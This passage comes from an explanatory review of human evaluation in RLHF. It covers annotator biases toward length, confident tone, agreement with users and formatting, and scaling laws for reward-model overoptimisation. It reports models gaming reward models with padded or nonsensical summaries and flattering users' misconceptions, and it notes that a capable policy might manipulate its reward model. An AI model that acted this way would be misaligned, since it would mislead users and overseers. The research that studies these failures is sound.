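A model that beats the references in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset may therefore still be mediocre, and one that imitates them well may learn to add facts that aren't in the source. Other datasets also have poor references. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites studies in which people often rated the references in well-established datasets poorly for relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency.

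### Asking about one fact at a time

To give an overall rating, an annotator must decide which facts matter, notice which are missing and combine these judgements into a number. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the task by dividing each reference summary into single facts, which they called atomic content units. Annotators saw one fact at a time and decided whether a model's summary contained it. The score is the share of the reference's facts that the summary includes.

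The young man's own summary of his beach date can serve as an example, with the two model-written summaries from the first section.

| Fact in his summary | In summary A? | In summary B? |
|---|---|---|
| This is a first date | No | Yes |
| It comes after three years in a relationship | No | No |
| They are going to the beach | Yes | Yes |
| He is terrified | No | No |
| He asks what to bring | Yes | Yes |
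| He asks what to do | Yes | Yes |

Summary A contains three of the six facts and summary B four. The two facts missing from both are the misleading ones, so a summary that repeated his mistakes would score higher. Mentioning that the date is tomorrow doesn't raise summary B's score. An invented fact wouldn't lower a summary's score either, except in a second version that the researchers calculated, which penalises length. If a summary is L times as long as the reference and L is greater than 1, this version multiplies the score by e^((1 − L)/c), where c controls the size of the penalty. GSum, a system from 2021, wrote summaries that averaged 78 words, while the references averaged 55. Its summaries included 44% of the references' facts, and the penalty reduced its score to 35%.

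Annotators agreed much better on this task, with a chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 among online workers in two earlier collections. The twelve systems tested on news included only 36% to 45% of the facts in the reference summaries.

The researchers then tested the older way of judging by having annotators from the same pool rate summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 under three conditions. The table also shows the correlation between each system's average score and the length of its summaries, where 1 would be perfect.

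| Basis for judgement | Agreement | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| The summary and the article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| The summary and the reference | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Single facts from the reference, with the length penalty | 0.75 (full collection) | −0.30 |

System scores based on ratings made with the article had a correlation of 0.93 with scores based on ratings made without it, even though only someone who has read the article can tell what a summary leaves out. Annotators seem to have judged mostly by qualities they could see in the summary itself, such as its length.

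A high correlation across twelve systems could also arise if better summaries simply look better, so the researchers examined four annotators individually. Each annotator's ratings with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but only 0.19 with other people's ratings of the same summaries with the article. Personal taste predicted a rating better than another reader's judgement did. The check was small, with about 20 examples per person, and some of the higher correlation may come from each person using the scale in a consistent way.

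These results are a reason to be cautious about earlier overall ratings, including the 2020 coverage ratings. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators far more thoroughly, so the same weakness may have affected them less. But their models improved most on coverage, which is the quality that a longer summary can most easily appear to have.

Fact counts are also biased, because they credit a summary only for facts that appear in the reference. When annotators had the article, they gave GPT-3's summaries an average of 3.76, the highest in a smaller comparison, and the references 2.94, the lowest. Yet GPT-3 included only 27% of the references' facts, while BRIO, a smaller system trained on such references, included 43%. Because these references often omit key points themselves, the fact count cannot show whether GPT-3 left out important facts or included different ones that were just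 as good.

One remedy is to take the facts from the source. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), annotators first list the major points of a story. Coverage is the share of those points that appear in the summary, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the story supports. A summary with ten facts, one of them invented, is 90% faithful. This method separates omissions from inventions, and a summary no longer scores higher for repeating a reference's mistakes, but annotators must still decide which points are major.

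It is also unclear what counts as one fact. If "what to bring" and "what to do" were a single fact, summary A's share would fall from 50% to 40% and summary B's from 67% to 60%. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues wrote all the facts themselves and acknowledged that a practical definition may be impossible. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises such methods because the content of each fact, or "unit", varies from one annotator to the next. The high agreement applies only to the second step, checking whether a summary contains facts that someone else has chosen. When annotators in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) judged the quality of the units, their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.87.

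### Marking the unsupported words

Annotators can instead highlight the exact words that the source doesn't support. These marks, called span annotations, show an editor what to correct and can give training a more precise signal than one score for the whole summary. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines several human-annotated datasets of this kind, three of which contain summaries. One of the three, from 2021, has summaries from systems older than today's large language models. The other two, RAGTruth and FaithBench, have summaries from language models, with ten models in FaithBench.

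| Dataset | Summaries | Average length in words | Unsupported words per summary | Share of words unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 dataset | 1,995 | 21 | 9.5 | 47% |
| FaithBench | 745 | 101 | 14.8 | 15% |
| RAGTruth | 900 | 124 | 3.6 | 3% |

Combining the three gives an average of 29%, but this is a poor guide to language models because more than half of the summaries come from the older systems. Without those, the average is about 9%, but FaithBench and RAGTruth still differ fivefold. Huang and Lane think that different instructions and different models both contribute to this difference. For example, FaithBench's annotators could mark a passage as unwanted, benign or questionable, and Huang and Lane had to convert these labels into yes or no.

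Annotators agree poorly about where the errors in a summary are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked errors in the same summaries, and the researchers used an F1 score to measure how well the marks matched. The score is 0 if no marks match and 1 if they all do. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the summaries and on how the researchers counted a match.

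Some of this disagreement is about where an error starts and ends. In the young man's summary, one annotator might mark "after 3 years in a relationship" and another "3 years", though both noticed the same error. But the scores are so low that the groups probably also noticed different errors. In one set of summaries, the groups marked similar numbers of errors, 176 and 154. Such counts may be good enough to compare two models, but one person's marks are a poor guide to which sentences need correcting.

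### Summaries by recent models

By 2023, some researchers thought that language models had largely solved summarisation, partly because people often preferred model-written summaries to the reference summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested this claim in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Their sources included very long Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages.

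For each of 1,820 sources, three annotators saw the five models' summaries and a human-written one in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six. The human summary ranked above each model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's for coherence.

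This looks like the reverse of the 2020 result, where annotators preferred model-written summaries to references. Models have not become worse since then, so the human summaries were probably better than the 2020 references. Editors had written the synopses of the novels, for instance, while the 2020 references were Reddit users' own summaries and news highlights. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had people write new summaries, which no model could have seen in training, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew. The human summaries generally compressed the source more, so greater length does not explain the preference.

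Agreement was unusually high for ratings of whole summaries, with an alpha of 0.72 to 0.78 for faithfulness, partly because of how the researchers selected annotators. Of 787 people who took a qualifying test, only the 167 whose ratings were close to experts' passed, and the researchers later excluded anyone whose ratings differed too much from the other annotators'. The results therefore describe what selected readers see, and a typical user might be more impressed by fluent writing.

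The ratings also do not show how often a summary contains a false statement, because a gap of half a point could come from occasional serious errors or many small ones. According to Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the remaining errors in such summaries are often subtle, such as a changed quantity, events in the wrong order, or a cause presented as an effect. These errors are most common in claims that require reasoning about the source.

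The results also depend on what counts as unsupported. An automatic check against the source alone scored the human summaries of scientific papers below the models' average. Their scores recovered when the researchers also checked claims against outside knowledge, because the human writers had often added true background. The 2020 annotators had treated such additions in news highlights as inventions. That rule is right for a summary that must report only what its source contains, but a reader who wants an explanation may welcome the extra facts.

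Omissions can remain common even when false statements are rare. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) tested 52 model-written summaries of mental health patients' records. An automatic judge found only five distorted claims across all the summaries, but it also found 257 events placed at the wrong point in time, about five per summary. Human annotators reviewed the judge's findings and could mark any that were not real mistakes. A separate automatic measure found that the summaries left out roughly half of the medical concepts in the records. A summary has to leave things out, so some of the missing concepts may not have been important. A judge that checks only the claims a summary makes cannot detect omissions.

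Wrong emphasis is even harder to count. Summary B of the wedding post contains no false statements, but it presents one of the writer's real worries as if it were the only one. A check for unsupported claims would find no error, and a fact count would penalise the summary only if someone had listed the other worries as important.

These problems get worse as the source gets longer, because an annotator may have to search hundreds of pages to confirm that a claim is false or a point is missing. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which annotation cost $200 to $250 and took 10 hours per book, not counting the time to read it. The 2025 paper's own human evaluation covered summaries of only one book. A later section describes an attempt to make the task easier by building book summaries from chapter summaries.

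Other researchers reduce what annotators have to read. For *Gavel* (2026), annotators identified checklist items in long summaries of legal cases without reading the case documents. The 40 summaries still required 5,442 item-level annotations, which record what each summary contains but don't test whether the content is true.

In *LOOMSUM* (2026), annotators judged single claims from summaries of long documents that combine text and tables. With each claim, they saw only the passages and tables that a program had retrieved as evidence, so their judgement depended on the program finding the right ones. All three annotators gave the same rating to between 69% and 75% of claims, depending on the quality they were judging. For another 19% to 25%, at least two of them differed by two points or more.

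## Which errors do annotators overlook or reward?

A reward model learns to reward any fault that annotators regularly miss or like. Researchers have closely studied four influences on annotators' judgement: an output's length, confident tone, agreement with the user, and layout. Each can be a good reason to prefer an output. For example, a longer summary may cover more of the post, and an output should agree with a user who is right. To identify annotators' mistakes, researchers have to separate each influence from the real qualities that often come with it.

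### Length

Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly to limit the effect of length. Their models still learned to write longer summaries than the references, because annotators preferred them. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to annotators' comparisons:

log-odds of preferring A's summary to B's = s(A) − s(B) + c × log(length of A's summary / length of B's summary)

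Each policy has a strength s, and c measures the effect of length. If the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero, leaving only the policies' strengths. Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the references by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size, but the feedback-trained model was still better at every length the team examined.

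Some of annotators' preference for length was probably reasonable. In the third section's editing test, annotators were asked only to make summaries better, and the published averages imply that about three-quarters of their improvements made the summary longer. This suggests that many summaries had left out something useful. The table gives the test results separately for edits that lengthened and shortened the summary.

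| Judge | Preferred the edit when it lengthened the summary | Preferred the edit when it shortened the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 88.6% | 76.2% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 89.2% | 66.0% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for shortening edits, 76.4% for annotators and 62.6% for the reward model. Either way, the reward model matched annotators on additions but undervalued cuts by 10 to 14 points. The 12-point gap between annotators' two figures might simply mean that adding a missing fact helps more than removing a spare phrase. That cannot explain why the reward model's gap was 23 points on the same edits, so training had enlarged whatever bias was in the comparisons.

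The reward model chose the longer summary more often than annotators did for one model's summaries, but not for the other's. Between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model, annotators chose the longer one 57% of the time and the reward model 60%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries, both figures were 54%.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the reward gained in reinforcement learning comes from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences, then grouped outputs from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges. Outputs in the same group are about equally long, so any gain in reward within a group must come from something other than length. The table compares the gain within groups with the total gain.

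| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers to questions | Annotators | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated automatically | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

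The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained outputs from both before and after training. The share was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer. WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets with annotators' comparisons, so the other two rows are better evidence about reward models in general than about human judgement.

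The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The formula scores only length, so with a target of 156 tokens, any 100-token answer scores 0.64. Policies trained on it beat the original models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. The judges were language models that simulated annotators, and they may favour length themselves, but they did not choose by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

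A mild preference among annotators can come to dominate training because the reward model amplifies it. In the WebGPT data, annotators chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most comparisons, and its predictions for them stayed close to 50%. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Length is easy to measure and slightly useful for predicting choices across the whole dataset, while the reasons behind most individual choices are hard to learn.

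Researchers could test whether annotators prefer longer summaries for the added information or just for the length by writing two longer versions of the same summary. For the beach post, one version could add that the couple will cycle there, and the other could add only "any advice at all would be really very welcome". Preferring the first version to the original is consistent with the 2020 instructions. Annotators who prefer the second to the original are rewarding padding, which is a fault under the "concise" criterion in those instructions.

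### Confidence

A confident tone can make a false statement harder to notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first measured how much errors affect a single overall score. One group of online workers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and another group rated their quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

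In the second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by adding an instruction to each request. They told the model either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. They also used instructions to write in simple or complex language. Annotators checked the outputs for errors without seeing these instructions, and the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

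| Tone | Factual errors, annotators | Factual errors, researchers | Misstatements of the request or source, annotators | Misstatements of the request or source, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

For outputs generated with no instruction about tone, annotators reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. The ratio fell to less than a tenth for assertive outputs and rose to more than half for cautious ones. The researchers checked at most about 60 outputs in each tone, so their error rates rest on roughly 6 to 14 errors each, too few to show that assertive outputs were less accurate than ordinary ones. They also acknowledged that their checks were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between their error rates and the annotators' is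 far too large to be chance.

Letting tone affect these judgements is an error rather than a matter of preference, because annotators were asked whether an output was factually incorrect, and tone has no bearing on that. First impressions also affected their answers in another way. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an output that a model had written for a different request. Annotators correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

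Overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the output seemed, but this is harder to interpret because a model that has a good answer may also state it more firmly. Complex language had a weaker correlation with overall ratings, at 0.53, and hardly changed how often annotators reported factual errors. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs annotators rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues took this as evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but called it preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways. The models all date from 2023, so the error rates in the table should not be applied to current models.

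Cautious outputs got the lowest overall ratings, but this is weak evidence about how annotators treat a good answer that admits a real doubt, because the hidden instruction had made the models act as if they were ignorant. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A low rating for that answer is fair. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

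This is also compatible with InstructGPT's habit of hedging, because InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to reward humility, while the people who rated overall quality for Hosking and colleagues used their own criteria. InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin may also have seemed well informed because it listed several factors and outcomes, whereas the answer about sloe gin seemed clueless. Annotators could easily reward caveats that sound expert and mark down those that sound ignorant, whether or not the question is actually uncertain.

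A better test would use questions with known answers, each with four replies: right and confident, right and hedged, wrong and confident, and wrong and hedged. Annotators with good judgement would prefer the confident reply when the answer is right and the hedged reply when it is wrong. Annotators who preferred the confident reply by the same margin in both cases would be responding to tone alone.

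### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the comparisons that train reward models. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to annotators' choices:

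P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. So these features captured most of what the reward model had learned.

With the other features equal, any single feature changed the probability that annotators chose a reply by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. Annotators thus moderately preferred agreement and also preferred truth. These preferences conflict only when the user is wrong, and the regression did not separate those cases.

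*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement with the user. The team at Meta used a language model to rate each reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time. The team applied this method to Anthropic's data, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

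| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures are not adjusted for length or detail, so some agreeable replies may have won because they were also longer or more detailed. The analysis is recent, but Anthropic's comparisons date from 2022 and reflect the judgements of annotators at that time.

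Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was +14.5 points in Anthropic's data, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The datasets diverged on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, with differences of +3.4, +23.4 and −2.3 respectively. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with these claims more strongly than with valid factual ones, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured replies that pushed back.

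Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its judgements contributed to this. Someone voting in Chatbot Arena is choosing a reply to their own message and may pick the one they enjoy most, while an annotator for Community Alignment may be thinking more deliberately about values. Stakes had no consistent effect. As they rose from low to high, the difference increased from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

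These results weaken the claim that models flatter people simply because annotators like flattery. But a dataset can teach sycophancy even if every choice in it is sound. If users are right in most of the conversations, annotators will usually have good reason to prefer replies that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. It could then also reward replies that agree with a user's mistakes.

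Annotators may also choose a sycophantic reply because it convinces them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they had a model write 4,096 replies that agreed with the misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. Five online workers then compared that reply with one that corrected the user and explained why. The workers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so flattery cannot explain their errors. The workers also had no internet access, and the false replies were selected much more carefully than those in ordinary data.

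The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained on human and AI judgements, showed a similar pattern. It scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. This suggests that much of the 95% reflected a preference for detailed replies over curt ones. Even a modest preference for agreement matters if training amplifies it, and the next section discusses a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

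### Formatting and tone

The best evidence on formatting comes from public rankings based on the votes of ordinary users. In Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into a single score for each language model, which determines its rank.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added four measures of style to this calculation:

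P(left reply wins) = σ(s(left) − s(right) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

The z terms are the differences between the two replies in length, headings, bold text and lists. The researchers divided the length difference by the replies' combined length, so a difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20. The scores s estimate how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting.

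GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. Some of the apparent preference for formatting is therefore probably a preference for long replies, which tend to have more formatting.

In 2025 Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, added emoji and tone to the regression. A language model classified each reply's tone without considering the user's prompt. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a model to insult them for fun, since a rude reply then follows the instruction. After the adjustment for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick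 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Public rankings still adjust for such effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a ranking from September 2025, lists response length, Markdown formatting and loading time among the influences the ranking controls for. Loading time can affect a vote even though it isn't part of the answer.

Annotators' preferences about layout look more like matters of taste than mistakes, unlike their failure to notice errors in assertive text. Headings help readers find a step in a long guide but are a nuisance in a two-line reply. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, layout was one of the most common reasons annotators disagreed, whereas a shared mistake would have produced agreement. An enthusiastic tone may also be pleasant, but it becomes a problem if it makes a wrong answer seem right.

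An experiment could show one group of annotators a formatted text and another group the same text without formatting. Higher ratings for the formatted version's ease of reading would reflect a legitimate preference, but higher ratings for its accuracy would mean that the formatting had misled annotators. The Arena analyses cannot make this distinction because they use votes on replies that differed in many ways. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials.

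### Correcting for style

Regression needs only the existing comparisons and works well for reporting results, but it can correct too much. Suppose one summariser consistently uses ten more words to include an extra important fact. If longer summaries also tend to win elsewhere in the data, the regression attributes part of that summariser's advantage to length and understates its quality. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which a reply that explains its reasoning is both longer and better. Adjusting the ranking also doesn't change the reward model, so a policy trained on the same votes will still learn to write at length.

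Singhal and colleagues balanced the reward model's training data by removing comparisons until longer and shorter outputs won equally often at each difference in length. They also tried adding artificial pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question beats a preferred answer to a different question. These pairs train the model to favour relevant answers. The table gives each model's accuracy on new comparisons and, in brackets, the correlation between its scores and length.

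| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Balancing removed the correlation for WebGPT but left a reward model barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. For Stack, a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time. For RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, and the resulting policy did worse than the ordinary one. Adding mismatched answers roughly halved the correlation for WebGPT without reducing accuracy, so it seems the safer of the two methods, though simulated judges did not consistently prefer its policies' answers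 either.

Singhal and colleagues also tried several ways to control length during reinforcement learning, but none worked in every setting. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers only 45% of the time. Rescaling the rewards shortened answers almost as much, to 128 tokens, with a 49% win rate. Subtracting a penalty for length stopped the reward from rising on two of the three tasks.

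None of these methods helps annotators notice a false statement. Asking about accuracy separately has some effect, because it makes annotators give more weight to the errors they notice. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an output for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. But the same people missed most of the factual errors the researchers found, so a separate question does little about errors that annotators don't see.

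Giving annotators tools for checking facts is not enough to ensure that they catch errors. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, yet the detection rates in the table above were still low. They paid £0.60 to check a pair of outputs for errors, and median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour. A typical annotator therefore probably spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven or more kinds of error, which leaves little time for looking anything up. Sharma and colleagues barred fact-checking tools because they wanted to know how well people judge outside their expertise. Neither study compared annotators with and without tools, so neither shows how much annotators would improve with more time and searching.

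Researchers could measure how time and access to search affect which errors annotators miss by planting errors in outputs and randomly varying how long annotators have and whether they can search. Because the errors are planted, researchers would know the right answer without relying on their own checks. Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance* and found a worrying bias in how people and language models rated answers with factual errors. Their raters included online workers and experts.

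Better detection of errors could greatly change which replies training selects. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the reply that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful reply reduced this to about 25%, the share of cases in which the model had written no truthful reply. Adding a user's explicit request for truthfulness to the text that the reward model scored also reduced sycophancy, but by much less.

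## What happens when a model is optimised hard against annotators' judgements?

A policy trained against a reward model learns to write whatever scores highly. At first, higher scores usually mean better outputs. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while people find the outputs worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### Two gaps

A bad output can score highly because of a prediction gap, where the reward model favours something annotators would reject, or a judgement gap, where annotators approve of something false or useless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their example of a judgement gap is a robotic hand from a 2017 experiment, which was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it was doing so.

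More labels of the same kind narrow the prediction gap but don't change the judgement gap. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a smoothly worded false summary to a clumsy true one. With 25 such comparisons, there is about a 15% chance that most labels favour the true summary and the reward model learns to favour it too. With 2,500, there is almost no chance of this. The extra labels make the reward model better at predicting annotators' choices, and therefore more likely to reward the false summary.

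### Summaries that only a reward model would like

Stiennon and colleagues measured the prediction gap in 2020. They trained several PPO policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last so that it could move further from its starting point. Annotators then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, annotators' preference for them fell further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, so summaries with a higher predicted win rate had a lower real one.

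The team published summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting model, compared with 14 nats for the final 6.7-billion-parameter summariser. If the 250 nats are spread evenly over 48 tokens, each token is about 180 times more probable than under the starting model.

One reference summary is about a 28-year-old man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The overoptimised version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight published overoptimised summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and some form of the non-word "thoghtwise", and end with a plea that includes "pls". Six mention an attempted compromise, but none of the eight reference summaries do.

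Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries still give the rough gist of the posts. They did not explain the style, but earlier tests of their reward models suggest a reason. Those models tended to score longer summaries higher, and the smaller one often scored a summary higher when a request for advice was added. The policy may have found wording that combined several such features in 48 tokens. Annotators had probably never judged anything like it, so the reward model had not been trained to score it low.

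### Why high scores become misleading

Some disappointment is inevitable whenever people select by an imperfect score. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. The outputs with the highest scores then tend to have lucky errors as well as high quality. On average:

true quality above the mean = score above the mean × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

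If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, an output that scores 3 points above the mean has an expected quality only 2 points above it. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this effect cannot explain why quality eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that more length is always better, although beyond some point it adds nothing. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same general explanation, that the reward model becomes less accurate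 on the policy's outputs as training changes them.

A capable policy might also manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Models have become far more capable since 2022, so the warning matters more now.

### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation precisely would take many human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of annotators. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

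The results fit two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let the starting model's gold reward be 0. Then:

Best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a (α in the paper) describes the initial gain, and b (β) describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values of a and b. The formula for reinforcement learning does not hold very close to the starting point, where it would imply an infinitely steep gain.

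For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero, so d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The table gives values on either side of the peak.

| KL divergence in nats | N | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

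In this example, choosing the best of 22,000 outputs gives no better result than choosing the best of 6, although the proxy score is much higher.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 55 nats. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and rises to 1.79. Modest improvements to a reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gold reward starts to fall. When Gao and colleagues increased the size of the proxy, a stayed about the same for reinforcement learning, while b fell smoothly.

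The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, then tried N up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference to the gold score, but going through the same ones four times did not.

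The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. Two sizes provide only weak evidence about much larger policies.

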